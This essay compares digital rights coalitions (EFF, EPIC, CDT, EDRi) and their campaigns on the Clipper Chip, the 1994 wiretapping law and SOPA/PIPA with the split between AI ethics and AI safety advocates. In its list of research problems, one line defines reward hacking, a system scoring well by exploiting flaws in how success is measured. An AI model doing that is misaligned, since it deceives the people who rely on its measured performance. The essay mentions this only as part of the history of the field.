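# Lessons from digital rights coalitions for AI safety policy campaigns

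## The groups involved and the terms of the dispute

Digital rights groups defend privacy, free expression and due process in the use of technology. The main ones in the United States are the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which dates from 1920 and works mostly on other civil liberties issues. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network based in Brussels, links several dozen national groups across Europe. Since the early 1990s these organisations have fought governments over encryption and surveillance, and companies over personal data. They have usually worked in coalitions, coordinating on a shared demand while keeping their own aims.

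Two newer sets of advocates now lobby the same legislatures about AI. AI ethics advocates are mainly concerned with present harm from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. AI safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophe, or about people losing control of advanced systems. It is an open question whether the two could form a durable coalition, one that still acts together after the fight that formed it ends. Thirty years of digital rights campaigning offer some evidence.

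### Digital rights groups

EFF grew out of a US Secret Service raid in early 1990. Agents tracing a document that someone had copied illegally from a telephone company's computer seized the machines of Steve Jackson, a games publisher in Austin, Texas. They later returned the computers and charged nobody, but the seizure had hurt his business, and government agents had gone through his customers' email and erased it. According to EFF's *Welcome Daily Show Viewers* (2026), Jackson looked for a civil liberties organisation to represent him and found none that understood the technology well enough. EFF was then founded by Mitch Kapor, former president of the software company Lotus, John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, and John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems. Kapor and Barlow announced it in Washington on 10 July 1990, according to Stanford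 Social Innovation Review's *The Invention of Digital Civil Society*. Jackson's case produced the first ruling that email deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call, and EFF has continued to bring lawsuits since.

EPIC opened on 29 April 1994 with a narrower focus. Its founders were the Fund for Constitutional Government and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a membership organisation for people who worked in computing. According to EPIC's *New Privacy Center Established* (1994), its director, Marc Rotenberg, said at the launch that it would take on the Clipper Chip (a government encryption scheme), medical records, the sale of consumer data and a proposal on telephone wiretapping.

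CDT followed at the end of the same year, after EFF split over its part in the 1994 wiretapping law. CDT's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) names Jerry Berman, who had been EFF's policy director, as one of five founders. Berman told the journalist Brock Meeks that the new group would concentrate on "on the ground public policy" (Meeks, *Changes in the Wind At EFF*, 1994). In practice that meant negotiating the text of bills with the people writing them.

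Unlike the American groups, EDRi has organisations as its members. Ten groups from seven EU countries founded it at a meeting in Berlin on 8 June 2002. According to EDRi's *European Digital Rights launches* (2002), they did so because more and more of the rules on the internet and interception came from the EU, and such rules had been arriving fast since 11 September 2001. EDRi is in effect a coalition with a permanent office. It had 47 members by 2022, according to EDRi (2023), and now has more than 50.

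The groups differ most visibly in their funding. EPIC takes no money from companies or government agencies. EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists revenue of about $3.0 million that year, with $1.6 million from grants and contributions and $1.4 million from awards in privacy lawsuits. Lawyers call these *cy pres* awards. When part of a class-action settlement cannot practicably reach the victims, the court gives that part to charities that work on the same problem.

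EFF once relied on corporate donors and now hardly does. *Cyberspace confrontation* (Garfinkel, 1994) reports contributions of $1,052,721 from Massachusetts charity records for 1993, including $312,546 from Kapor and $155,000 from telecommunications companies, with AT&T and Microsoft giving $75,000 each. The accounts in EFF's *AR 2024* show income of $33.2 million, of which individuals gave $19.2 million and companies $0.9 million, or under 3%. However, gifts under $1,000 made up only about an eighth of the total, while bequests supplied $11.7 million and a single court award $5.7 million. EFF stresses its membership numbers to donors, saying that courts and legislatures listen more closely when it can tell them it speaks for 30,000 members.

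CDT started with money from AT&T, Bell Atlantic, Nynex, Apple and Microsoft, according to Meeks, and companies kept talking to it afterwards. CRN's *Do The Tech Watchdog Groups Need Watching?* gives the example of eBay, which met with CDT before releasing a toolbar that warned users about fraudulent websites. EPIC did not advise technology vendors. The argument for CDT's approach is that a group that sees a product before release can still get it changed. But Jeff Chester, president of the Center for Digital Democracy, told The Intercept (2019) that the technology industry's money for privacy think tanks was tantamount to funding lobbyists. EDRi takes a middle position. Under the rules in its *Funding*, corporate donations may make up at most 30% of a year's budget, and no single donation may exceed 7.5% of the previous year's income.

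EPIC refuses corporate money but has been willing to compromise on legislation. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, told Maryland senators that Connecticut's privacy law, which industry often holds up as a model for other states, was "fake privacy protection". Yet in September 2024 EPIC and Consumer Reports published what EPIC called a compromise bill. They wrote it as a set of amendments to the Connecticut law because legislators in many states insisted on starting from that text.

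### AI ethics and AI safety advocates

AI ethics came out of the humanities and social sciences as much as out of computing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. Its researchers work on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. When such a system does harm, they tend to look for the cause in existing social inequities that the system has absorbed and spread more widely. The field's institutions include the AI Now Institute in New York, the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru set up in 2021 after leaving Google. Typical demands are bans on particular uses, such as face recognition by the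 police, audits for bias, a right to contest automated decisions, and a say for affected people in whether a system should be built at all.

This camp overlaps with the digital rights groups. In 2024 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate OpenAI's practices and a faulty system by the consultancy Deloitte that decides who qualifies for Medicaid in Texas. An AI ethics group might have filed either complaint. The two camps also share donors. The Ford Foundation is among the funders of EFF, EPIC and EDRi. The European AI & Society Fund, which also funds EDRi, supported 60 organisations in 2025, more than half of them social and environmental justice groups, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

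AI safety has a different ancestry. Roytburg and Miller start it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that any superintelligence built by current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. A 2016 paper by machine learning researchers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned worries of this sort into an engineering agenda. It named five problems:

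- harmful side effects of pursuing a goal
- reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise work that is too plentiful or too hard for people to check
- safe exploration, so that a system can try new actions without doing damage
- robustness when the world stops resembling the training data

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, shaped the AI safety field and supplies much of its funding, mainly through the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are among the field's better-known advocacy organisations. They and their allies typically ask for tests of dangerous capabilities before a model's release, outside audits, reports of serious incidents and protection for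 whistleblowers. Some want to halt development of the most advanced AI.

Funding is a source of tension between the camps. In *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, an interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS, Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute says that in India funders readily pay for safety institutes and guardrails but drop anyone who says "we do not need AI in policing". That is one person's experience in one country, and the 60 organisations on the European fund's list show that critical work gets funded in some places.

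The camps also argued publicly in 2023 over open letters about AI risk, and Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, uses the nicknames "AI doomers" and "AI ethicists" for them. To measure the division, Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 papers from twelve research conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each by its vocabulary as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one camp, but the division is less sharp than that suggests. The figure matches their separate results for each camp (73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers) if it excludes every author with work on both sides, and such authors make up 51% of those with two or more papers. The test for "mixed" is loose, however, since a single keyword from the other field is enough. Specialists do keep to their own camp, but many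 researchers publish in both fields. Co-authorship is also different from political cooperation, such as signing a joint letter to a senator.

### Why groups form coalitions

The most obvious reason to form a coalition is limited staff. EPIC listed 23 staff members in 2024. That year they filed comments with federal agencies including the Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the European Commission, and worked on bills in Maryland, Vermont, Maine and Massachusetts. No group that size can cover a whole field. In a coalition, one member can draft, another can sue, and a third can ask its supporters to call their representatives.

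A politically mixed coalition can also reach more legislators. Where two parties share power, a bill usually needs votes from both, and a conservative legislator's office that ignores the ACLU may well return a call from a gun owners' association or a small-government think tank. EPIC sought such access at its launch by putting John B. Anderson, a former Republican congressman who had run for president as an independent, on its advisory board.

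Coalitions also gain credibility from unlikely partners, because legislators discount what they expect to hear. A civil liberties group that objects to a surveillance bill tells them almost nothing new, but the same objection from a telephone company or a retired police chief gives them a reason to read the bill. The effect depends on the partners being independent of each other, which is why corporate donations cause so much trouble. If the company is also paying the civil liberties group, their agreement is no longer surprising.

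In an article that Consumer Watchdog carries, Colin Bennett, who wrote a book about privacy advocates, described them as "a very loose network" without a single leader. Such networks can still act together, as when EPIC, the ACLU, CDT and EFF signed a joint letter with a long list of European groups on 23 May 2002, eight years after a quarrel had separated CDT and EFF. Statewatch's *Coalition asks European Parliament to vote against data retention* (2002) reproduces the letter, whose only request was a "no" vote on rules that would have had telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' communications.

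It helped that the groups were opposing a bill. People with incompatible reasons can oppose the same bill without saying what should replace it, whereas supporting one requires them to agree on a text.

### Blocking campaigns and enacting campaigns

A blocking campaign tries to stop a law or policy, and succeeds if nothing passes. An enacting campaign tries to pass a law, and must win at every stage of the process. The gap between the two is larger than most people guess, and some arithmetic with invented figures shows it. Suppose a bill has to clear six stages: a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president's signature. Give it a 70% chance at each stage, and assume that the stages are independent, so that success at one tells you nothing about the next. Its chance of becoming law is

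0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. Opponents need only one stage, and they have an 88% chance of getting it. For even odds the supporters would need about 89% at every stage.

In practice, the stages are not independent. A bill that is popular in one chamber tends to be popular in the other, which raises its chance of passing above 12%. If all six stages always went the same way, the chance would be 70%. Opponents also have to block the bill every time it is reintroduced. If sponsors introduce a bill with a 12% chance of passing in five successive sessions, the chance that it passes at least once is about 47%.

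Some features of legislation shift these odds, and they come up again and again:

- **Must-pass bill:** a bill the legislature cannot let fail, such as the annual US defence bill. Members attach disputed measures to it so that the measures share its near-certain passage.
- **Sunset:** a date on which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. A sunset swaps the two sides' positions, since the law's defenders must now win at every stage and its critics need only one.
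- **Preemption:** a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Floor preemption overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, so that states remain free to go further.
- **Private right of action:** the right of individuals to sue over a violation without waiting for a regulator.
- **Salience:** how much the general public notices and cares about an issue.

Digital rights groups generally want a private right of action because regulators are few and busy, while companies generally resist it because class actions are expensive. The groups also have a financial stake, since their 2024 accounts include money from privacy settlements, $6.1 million for EFF and $1.4 million for EPIC. Opponents can fairly mention this, though it does not make the groups' argument wrong.

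Salience is easy to confuse with agreement. When EPIC launched, it cited a 1993 Harris poll in which 80% of Americans said they were concerned about threats to their privacy. Expressing concern to a pollster takes almost no effort. Legislators notice salience when voters raise an issue unprompted or call about a particular vote, and an issue can have the support of a large majority for decades without either happening.

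### What counts as a win

The first test of whether a coalition won is how the final law or policy compares with what the coalition asked for. This is fairly easy to check when the coalition wanted to block a measure, since the measure either passed or did not. When the coalition wanted to enact a bill, checking means reading the final text, because a bill can keep its title but lose most of its content before it passes.

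The second test is whether the result held five years later. In a review of its first twenty years, EDRi found that EU governments were undoing some of its earlier wins, on airline passenger records and data retention, by working around court rulings or passing new restrictive laws. Five years is an arbitrary line, but long enough for a new government to take office and for a defeated bill to return under another name. No AI campaign that began in 2023 or later can meet this test before 2028.

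The third is whether the coalition survived, meaning that its members went on to act together on something else. The signatories of the 2002 letter on data retention did well by that measure. Sixteen days after sending it, at least three of them (Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands, the Chaos Computer Club from Germany and Electronic Frontier Finland) helped found EDRi in Berlin.

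## The Clipper Chip and the 1994 wiretapping law

In the early 1990s, the FBI was worried that telephone companies were replacing analogue equipment with digital, which made some wiretaps harder to place, and that ordinary people were gaining access to strong encryption, which could make even a working wiretap useless. The government responded to encryption with a microchip and to digital telephone equipment with a bill in Congress. Some officials saw the two as one plan, and declassified documents quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2005) describe the bill as a "beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix". Digital rights groups joined the computer industry in opposing the chip, which failed, but they fell out with each other over the bill, which passed.

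### How key escrow worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, the key, can read it. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI asked in a classified 1992 report for encryption that would protect legitimate users but that police could decrypt in real time, and argued for banning any encryption that did not meet these requirements. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried more narrowly about good encryption in products from large companies. Stewart Baker, its general counsel at the time, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected hobbyists and small firms to make mistakes it could exploit.

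In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on any ordinary telephone. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative that gave wiretappers a way in, and that the government persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy a large number of the devices. Each device cost over $1,000. AT&T withdrew the original version, and the White House announced the NSA's design, the Clipper Chip, on 16 April 1993.

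The chip relied on key escrow, meaning that a third party keeps a copy of the key. It worked like this:

1. Every chip had a serial number and a permanent key of its own, the unit key. The government split a copy of the unit key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and the other to the Treasury. Neither could decrypt anything alone.
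2. When a call began, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key for that call. The chips scrambled the speech with it, using Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret.
3. Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number, the session key locked under the unit key, and a checksum, a short number that let the receiving chip test whether the field was genuine. A chip would decrypt nothing until it had received a field that passed.
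4. Agents with a court order recorded the call and the field, read the serial number and took it to the two agencies. The two parts together unlocked the session key, and the session key unlocked the call.

Skipjack itself was strong. Its keys were 80 bits long, against 56 for DES, the standard commercial cipher. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so searching through all of them would take 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as long. Outside experts who reviewed the cipher for the government concluded that it would be 36 years before breaking Skipjack by such a search cost the same as breaking DES did in 1993. That figure follows if computing costs halve every eighteen months (24 × 1.5 = 36).

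Companies could decline to use the chip, but export controls gave the government leverage over them. US law classed encryption products as munitions, and the government usually refused licences to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Many firms could not afford to make two versions, so Americans often got the weaker one too. Companies that used Clipper could export strong encryption.

### The campaign against the chip

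Cryptographers objected that a store of everyone's keys would be a constant target for thieves, and that nobody outside the government could examine the secret cipher. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of modern public-key cryptography, told Congress in May 1993 that the plan would damage business security and civil rights without improving law enforcement. Companies disliked having only one supplier for the chip. Civil liberties groups doubted that the government would follow its own rules on access, and many people suspected that a ban on other encryption would follow.

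A loose alliance opposed the chip. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, one of EPIC's two parent organisations, as coordinating much of the protest. In January 1994 the organisation sent the White House a letter from more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy advocates. The Cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who saw encryption as a defence against the state, planned a boycott of AT&T. EFF coordinated a working group of privacy advocates and companies, including Apple, IBM, Microsoft, Sun and AT&T. As a member, AT&T signed a letter of concern about the chip while selling telephones that contained it. Critics in Congress included Democrats such as Patrick Leahy and, later, Republicans such as Conrad Burns, John Ashcroft and Bob Goodlatte, who mostly talked about business.

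An electronic petition against the Clipper Chip drew over 50,000 signatures, a very large number for 1994. Only two of the 320 public comments NIST received were favourable, and in a CNN/Time poll that March, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. The comments are weak evidence of public feeling, because EFF (1994) told its members that it had gathered over 90% of them. The poll probably measured dislike of wiretapping more than views on escrow. Surveys by the Bureau of Justice Statistics had long found Americans against wiretapping by about three to one, but Congress still passed the wiretapping bill in 1994.

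The administration nonetheless adopted the chip's design as a federal standard in February 1994. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a later device from the same family, which the NSA had lent him. He found that a modest amount of automated trial and error could produce a bogus access field that the receiving chip would accept. The call would still be fully encrypted with Skipjack, but agents who recorded it could not use the field to decrypt it. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective and was "available on a strictly voluntary basis". This reply did little to help, since the case for Clipper rested on guaranteed access.

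Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the final blow. Blaze writes, more modestly, that the paper may have sped up a failure that was coming anyway. Later history supports Blaze, because officials kept promoting key escrow for another three years.

### Key recovery and export controls

The next versions dropped the special chip. Companies would build escrow into their own software, and private agents certified by the government would hold the keys. In October 1996 the administration offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building such "key recovery", with their licences up for renewal every six months. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop it, and over fifty eventually joined. One member was RSA, a cryptography company whose president, Jim Bidzos, had lobbied harder against Clipper than almost anyone.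 He told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help and others did not want to refuse the government outright. In September 1997 he attacked key recovery in The New York Times while his company still belonged to the alliance. Privacy groups evidently could not count on their industry partners to keep opposing escrow on principle.

Meanwhile, the expert evidence had turned against the government. Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy. The council's 1996 report advised Congress not to ban making, selling or using any kind of encryption within the United States. It also found that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, which weakened officials' appeals to secrecy. The council still supported export controls, but wanted them relaxed.

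In 1997 CDT brought together eleven specialists to study the engineering of key recovery, leaving civil liberties aside. They judged that a system on the scale the FBI wanted would be less secure, more expensive and beyond what the field knew how to build. One of them, John Gilmore, was a founder of EFF, so people from the two organisations were working together again within three years of their split. That year the OECD, a group of rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

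The export controls were also challenged in court. Phil Karn, an engineer, learned from the State Department that he could freely export a printed book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk holding the same code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued with EFF's backing in 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that code is speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government changed the rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and lawyers have since applied that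 argument to AI models.

The SAFE Act, a bill to free encryption exports and forbid mandatory escrow, had 258 sponsors in the House, a clear majority, but did not become law. The administration loosened the export rules without legislation. In 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and in September 1999 it announced the end of nearly all limits on retail encryption exports. The new regulations took effect in January 2000.

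### Why key escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin made the most careful attempt to answer this question, interviewing 11 of the 55 participants they contacted. They conclude that industry decided the outcome by persuading the White House that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" and said that officials were more receptive to its arguments than to those about privacy. He recalled that briefings for senior officials never mentioned the court cases. Richard George of the NSA was the only interviewee who saw little influence from industry, and he credited the court rulings and public anger instead.

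The study's evidence is thin because it relies on eleven people's memories of events about 25 years earlier, and several of them had a record to defend. Its account of the court cases also ends in 1997, when key escrow was fading. The appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, four months before the White House gave up on export controls, and the timing suggests that the ruling added to the pressure.

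Still, the commercial evidence supports the interviews, and the chip would probably have failed even without a campaign against it. A trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market by June 1993, slightly more than the 133 American ones. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found over 500 foreign companies making or distributing such products. Clipper also did poorly in the domestic market. As Blaze points out, software was making encryption almost free just as the government asked people to buy special hardware for it, and AT&T was the only company that ever produced a full product with the chip.

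Advocacy was still relevant, because a product that nobody wants can survive if the law requires it. The FBI had argued for such a requirement, and bills favouring escrow died in Congress. The cryptographers gave legislators a reason to distrust the FBI that had nothing to do with profits or sympathy for suspects. The critics also had the advantage of only needing to block new legislation. Export controls were already in force, so a deadlocked Congress left them in place, and it took companies with access to the president to change them. Baker's summary seems about right: "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", and privacy groups without industry are much less formidable.

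The victory easily passed the five-year test, with two qualifications. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and phones still accepted the weak export-grade keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could force connections to use them. The alliance with industry also looks less comfortable now. In 2024, the president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, argued that campaigners cannot simply repeat their 1990s strategy when companies themselves collect personal data on a vast scale.

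### The deal over the wiretapping bill

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could tap them. The FBI had wanted such a law since 1992, and EFF got much of the credit for stopping the first version. In March 1994 EFF's working group of companies and civil liberties organisations was still attacking the FBI's new draft. A few months later Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had helped block the earlier proposals, concluded that Congress would pass some version of the law that year, so they decided to write a narrower bill and asked EFF to help.

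EFF (1994) said when they introduced it in August that such a law was still unnecessary, but listed what the negotiators had won:

- The duty fell on telephone companies and other common carriers, and not on internet providers, email or online services.
- Carriers did not have to decrypt messages unless they held the key.
- An employee of the carrier had to switch on each tap, so police could not do it remotely.
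- Police needed a court order, based on "specific and articulable facts", to get records of whom someone emailed or what they looked at online. Until then a subpoena had been enough.
- Industry bodies would write the technical standards, and anyone could complain to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) if a tapping method threatened privacy or security.

Congress passed the bill by voice vote in early October, and the president signed it on his way to a peace ceremony in the Middle East. EPIC, the ACLU and most other civil liberties organisations had called for its defeat.

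EFF argued for negotiating because it saw the realistic choice as one between this bill and a worse one. The wiretapping law was the top priority of the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, and a Democratic Congress was unlikely to refuse a Democratic president's appointee. EFF's executive director, Andrew Taubman, told Garfinkel that that session of Congress looked like the best chance to get privacy protections, because "many of our friends were retiring" or losing their seats. The elections that November brought the expected turnover and gave Republicans both houses. The Oklahoma City bombing five months later is unlikely to have made Congress more sceptical of the FBI.

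Marc Rotenberg of EPIC thought the FBI had not proved that it needed the bill. *Special Issue on the Digital Telephony Bill* (Weinstein, Denning and Rotenberg, October 1994) includes an exchange in which he pointed out that wiretaps led to about 2,000 of the 14 million arrests in the United States in 1991. Freeh's main evidence was a survey of 183 cases in which technology had frustrated investigators. EPIC sued to see the survey, and the FBI answered that releasing some twenty pages would take five years. A judge gave it thirty days, but by then the bill was days from passing. Rotenberg wanted to delay the bill until the next Congress so that groups shut out of the drafting could take part.

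Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who had also defended Clipper, replied that the bill only preserved an existing power. She and the bill's critics disagreed most sharply about security. In a 1992 memo, the General Services Administration, which buys the federal government's telephone equipment, had warned that the FBI's plan would make it easier for criminals, foreign spies and hackers to get into the phone network. Denning answered that the memo was about an earlier draft, and that the privacy and security requirements in the new bill would probably make telephone switches safer.

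We can't know what would have happened in 1994 if EFF had not taken part in the negotiations. A delay of a few weeks would have killed the bill for that session, and a united opposition had stopped the FBI before. But EPIC would have had to win again in 1995 and every year after. A group that wants to amend a bill also has to be willing to see it pass. EFF's involvement helped the sponsors considerably because it gave them a civil liberties organisation to point to.

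### The split at EFF

Many of EFF's members saw the deal as a betrayal. Rotenberg charged that EFF had dropped its objections when the telephone companies dropped theirs, once the government agreed to pay the companies up to $500 million for the work. The companies were donors to EFF, and the sequence of events fits his accusation. It also fits EFF's explanation that a cap on the money would limit how much surveillance equipment the FBI could order. EFF even wanted the bill to say that carriers had to do only what the government had paid for. That demand served privacy and the companies equally well, so it doesn't show which of them EFF had in mind.

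In October, EFF's board decided to leave what John Perry Barlow called "the sausage factory" of Washington lawmaking. Jerry Berman, the policy director who had brokered the deal, left with the policy staff to found CDT. The reasons for the split were mixed. Meeks reported that the board dismissed Berman for poor management of the organisation, which Berman denied, and that board members generally thought the negotiation was well done. Barlow also defended the deal, and complained about how much credibility EFF had lost among people who had not looked at what it achieved. The objections came mostly from members, who had joined EFF expecting it to fight.

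The quarrel continued over funding. According to Garfinkel (1995), in *A Hackers Group Is Hacked*, privacy advocates from a range of organisations met in January 1995 and vowed to stop Congress from appropriating the $500 million. EFF's new leaders had to reverse their position, defend the money against their natural allies, or stay out of the dispute. Congress approved the funding in 1996.

CDT prospered as a negotiator, and eWeek's *Bridge to the Hill* describes it as Capitol Hill's "nerve center" for civil liberties questions about the internet. EFF returned to litigation with Bernstein's case. Arguably, the split gave the movement a better, if unplanned, division of labour.

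### What became of the compromise

CDT's *CALEA Background* (2010) says that Congress meant the law to preserve but not expand police wiretapping. The FBI began testing that limit almost immediately, and EFF accused it of doing everything it could to pressure the industry into building more than the law required.

The exclusion of the internet lasted eleven years. The statute let the FCC extend the duty to any service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. In 2005, at the request of the FBI and other agencies, the FCC used that clause to cover broadband providers and internet calling services that connect to the telephone network. CDT, EFF and EPIC, on the same side again, challenged the decision in court alongside universities and libraries, and lost by two votes to one in 2006. Email, websites and messaging apps remained exempt. But EFF had negotiated an exclusion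 that the FCC's five commissioners could narrow without a vote in Congress once telephone calls moved to the internet.

The encryption clause has held up far better. CALEA does not require carriers to decrypt communications they have no key to, so it has never prevented end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating have the keys. The rule on records had mixed results. It set a standard stricter than a subpoena's but weaker than a warrant's, and police used it to collect months of mobile phone location history until the Supreme Court required a warrant for that in 2018.

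The security question came back in October 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into the networks of Verizon, AT&T and other carriers and reached the systems the carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI confirmed in November that the intruders had copied some information subject to law enforcement requests. The General Services Administration had feared something very similar in 1992, and a commentary carried by Common Dreams (2010) had cited a Chinese hack of Google's systems for complying with law enforcement requests.

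Salt Typhoon is strong evidence for EPIC's side, though it does not settle the argument. The intruders were deep in the carriers' networks and would have found plenty to steal even without wiretap systems. Even if the bill had failed, carriers would have needed some way to obey court orders. But the law made a built-in wiretap capability standard across the industry, and none of the limits EFF won could remove the risk of intruders exploiting it. For example, requiring an employee to switch on each tap restrains the police but does little against a spy who already controls the network.

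The encryption clause, however, turned out to matter widely. In December 2024 federal cybersecurity officials advised people at high risk of such spying to use only end-to-end encrypted communications. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA's security requirement obliged carriers to protect their networks from intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November under a new majority.

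## The defeat of the SOPA and PIPA copyright bills

Digital rights groups and technology companies had opposed the Clipper Chip together, and in 2011 they joined again to fight two copyright bills. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) was before the House of Representatives and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) was before the Senate. Both bills had bipartisan sponsors and the backing of the film and music industries, and people in Washington expected them to pass. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia and thousands of other websites blacked out their pages in protest. Two days later, the lawmakers managing the bills shelved them.

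### What the bills would have done

The bills targeted foreign websites that distributed pirated films and music or sold counterfeit goods. Existing law let copyright owners demand that an American site remove a particular file, and it let the government seize domain names registered in the United States. Immigration officials seized 350 domain names between June 2010 and November 2011. These powers did not cover sites registered and run abroad, so the bills focused on the American companies that connected those sites to their customers.

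The procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* sets it out, began with the Attorney General asking a federal court for an order against the site, or against its domain name if nobody could find the owner. Officials could then serve the order on four kinds of business:

- **Internet providers** had to stop the name from working. When someone types a domain name, a server looks up the numerical address of the computer behind it, and the provider's server would no longer give the answer.
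- **Search engines** had to remove links to the site.
- **Payment firms** had to stop processing purchases by American customers.
- **Advertising networks** had to stop running the site's ads or placing ads on it.

Both bills let copyright owners sue over American as well as foreign sites and obtain court orders against payment firms and advertising networks. SOPA gave these firms five days to comply. As introduced, SOPA also let a copyright owner send them a notice without going to court, with the same five-day deadline. Because the bills' definitions included sites that "facilitate" infringement, opponents feared that they would cover ordinary services where users store or share files.

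### Why they had so much support

PIPA had 40 co-sponsors and SOPA had 31. ProPublica's *H.R.3261* lists 16 of SOPA's as Democrats and 15 as Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *A bipartisan attempt to regulate the Internet?* (2011) attributed this rare agreement to the influence of the US Chamber of Commerce and the Motion Picture Association of America. Consistent with this, MapLight's *Sponsors of SOPA Act Pulled in 4 Times as Much in Contributions* reported that SOPA's sponsors had received $1,983,596 from the entertainment industry since the start of 2009, compared with $524,977 from software and internet firms.

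The bills also had a case in their favor. *Senate Report 112-39* cites an estimate that piracy cost the US economy $58 billion a year and 375,375 jobs. The estimate was shaky, and Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute criticized it in detail in January 2012, but foreign piracy sites did exist and were beyond the reach of American courts. Even the White House, when it declined to support the bills, said it wanted some law against these sites.

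Digital rights groups could not count on their usual allies. PIPA's author was Patrick Leahy, who had criticised the Clipper Chip and helped write the narrower wiretapping bill of 1994. Copyright law had also long been negotiated among industries, with users largely absent, so a bill that the main industries wanted looked routine.

### From the first warnings to the blackout

Leahy introduced the first version, the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act, in September 2010. The technology news sites CNET, Wired and Techdirt raised the alarm, and EFF published a letter in which 87 internet engineers warned that the bill could fragment the domain name system. Demand Progress, a new left-leaning group, started a petition that eventually collected over 300,000 signatures.

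The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in November. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, then placed a hold on it, meaning he would object to bringing it to the floor by unanimous consent, and the bill died when that Congress ended. When the committee approved PIPA by voice vote in May 2011, Wyden placed a hold on it the same day. His two holds kept the bills off the Senate floor for fourteen months, which gave the small campaign against them time to grow.

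The House Judiciary Committee held its hearing on SOPA on 16 November 2011. Fight for the Future, a group co-founded by Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson, proposed that websites black out that day. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, recalls in its article *Remembering The Fight Against SOPA 10 Years Later* that he thought this was an awful idea, because a flop would show Congress how weak the coalition was. More than 6,000 sites took part in what the organisers called American Censorship Day. The blogging site Tumblr connected its users to their representatives by telephone, and the organisers counted 80,000 calls.

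In December the committee published a list of companies backing SOPA, hoping to show that businesses supported the bill. In response, a Reddit user proposed that people move their domain names away from Go Daddy, a registrar on the list. Go Daddy dropped its support the next day. Reddit announced its own blackout on 10 January, and more than 2,000 Wikipedia contributors took part in the decision to join it.

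Most of the figures for the 18 January protest come from its organizers. According to SOPA Strike's *SOPA Timeline*, 115,000 sites joined in, 50,000 of which blacked out all or part of their pages, and the protest produced 10 million petition signatures, 3 million emails and over 100,000 calls to Congress. Google's petition had 4.5 million signatures by early afternoon in California (Los Angeles Times, *Wikipedia*, 2012) and 7 million by the next day (Lee, *SOPA protest by the numbers*, 2012). Wikipedia's black page drew 162 million views, and 8 million American readers used the site to look up their members of Congress, though it is not known how many then called.

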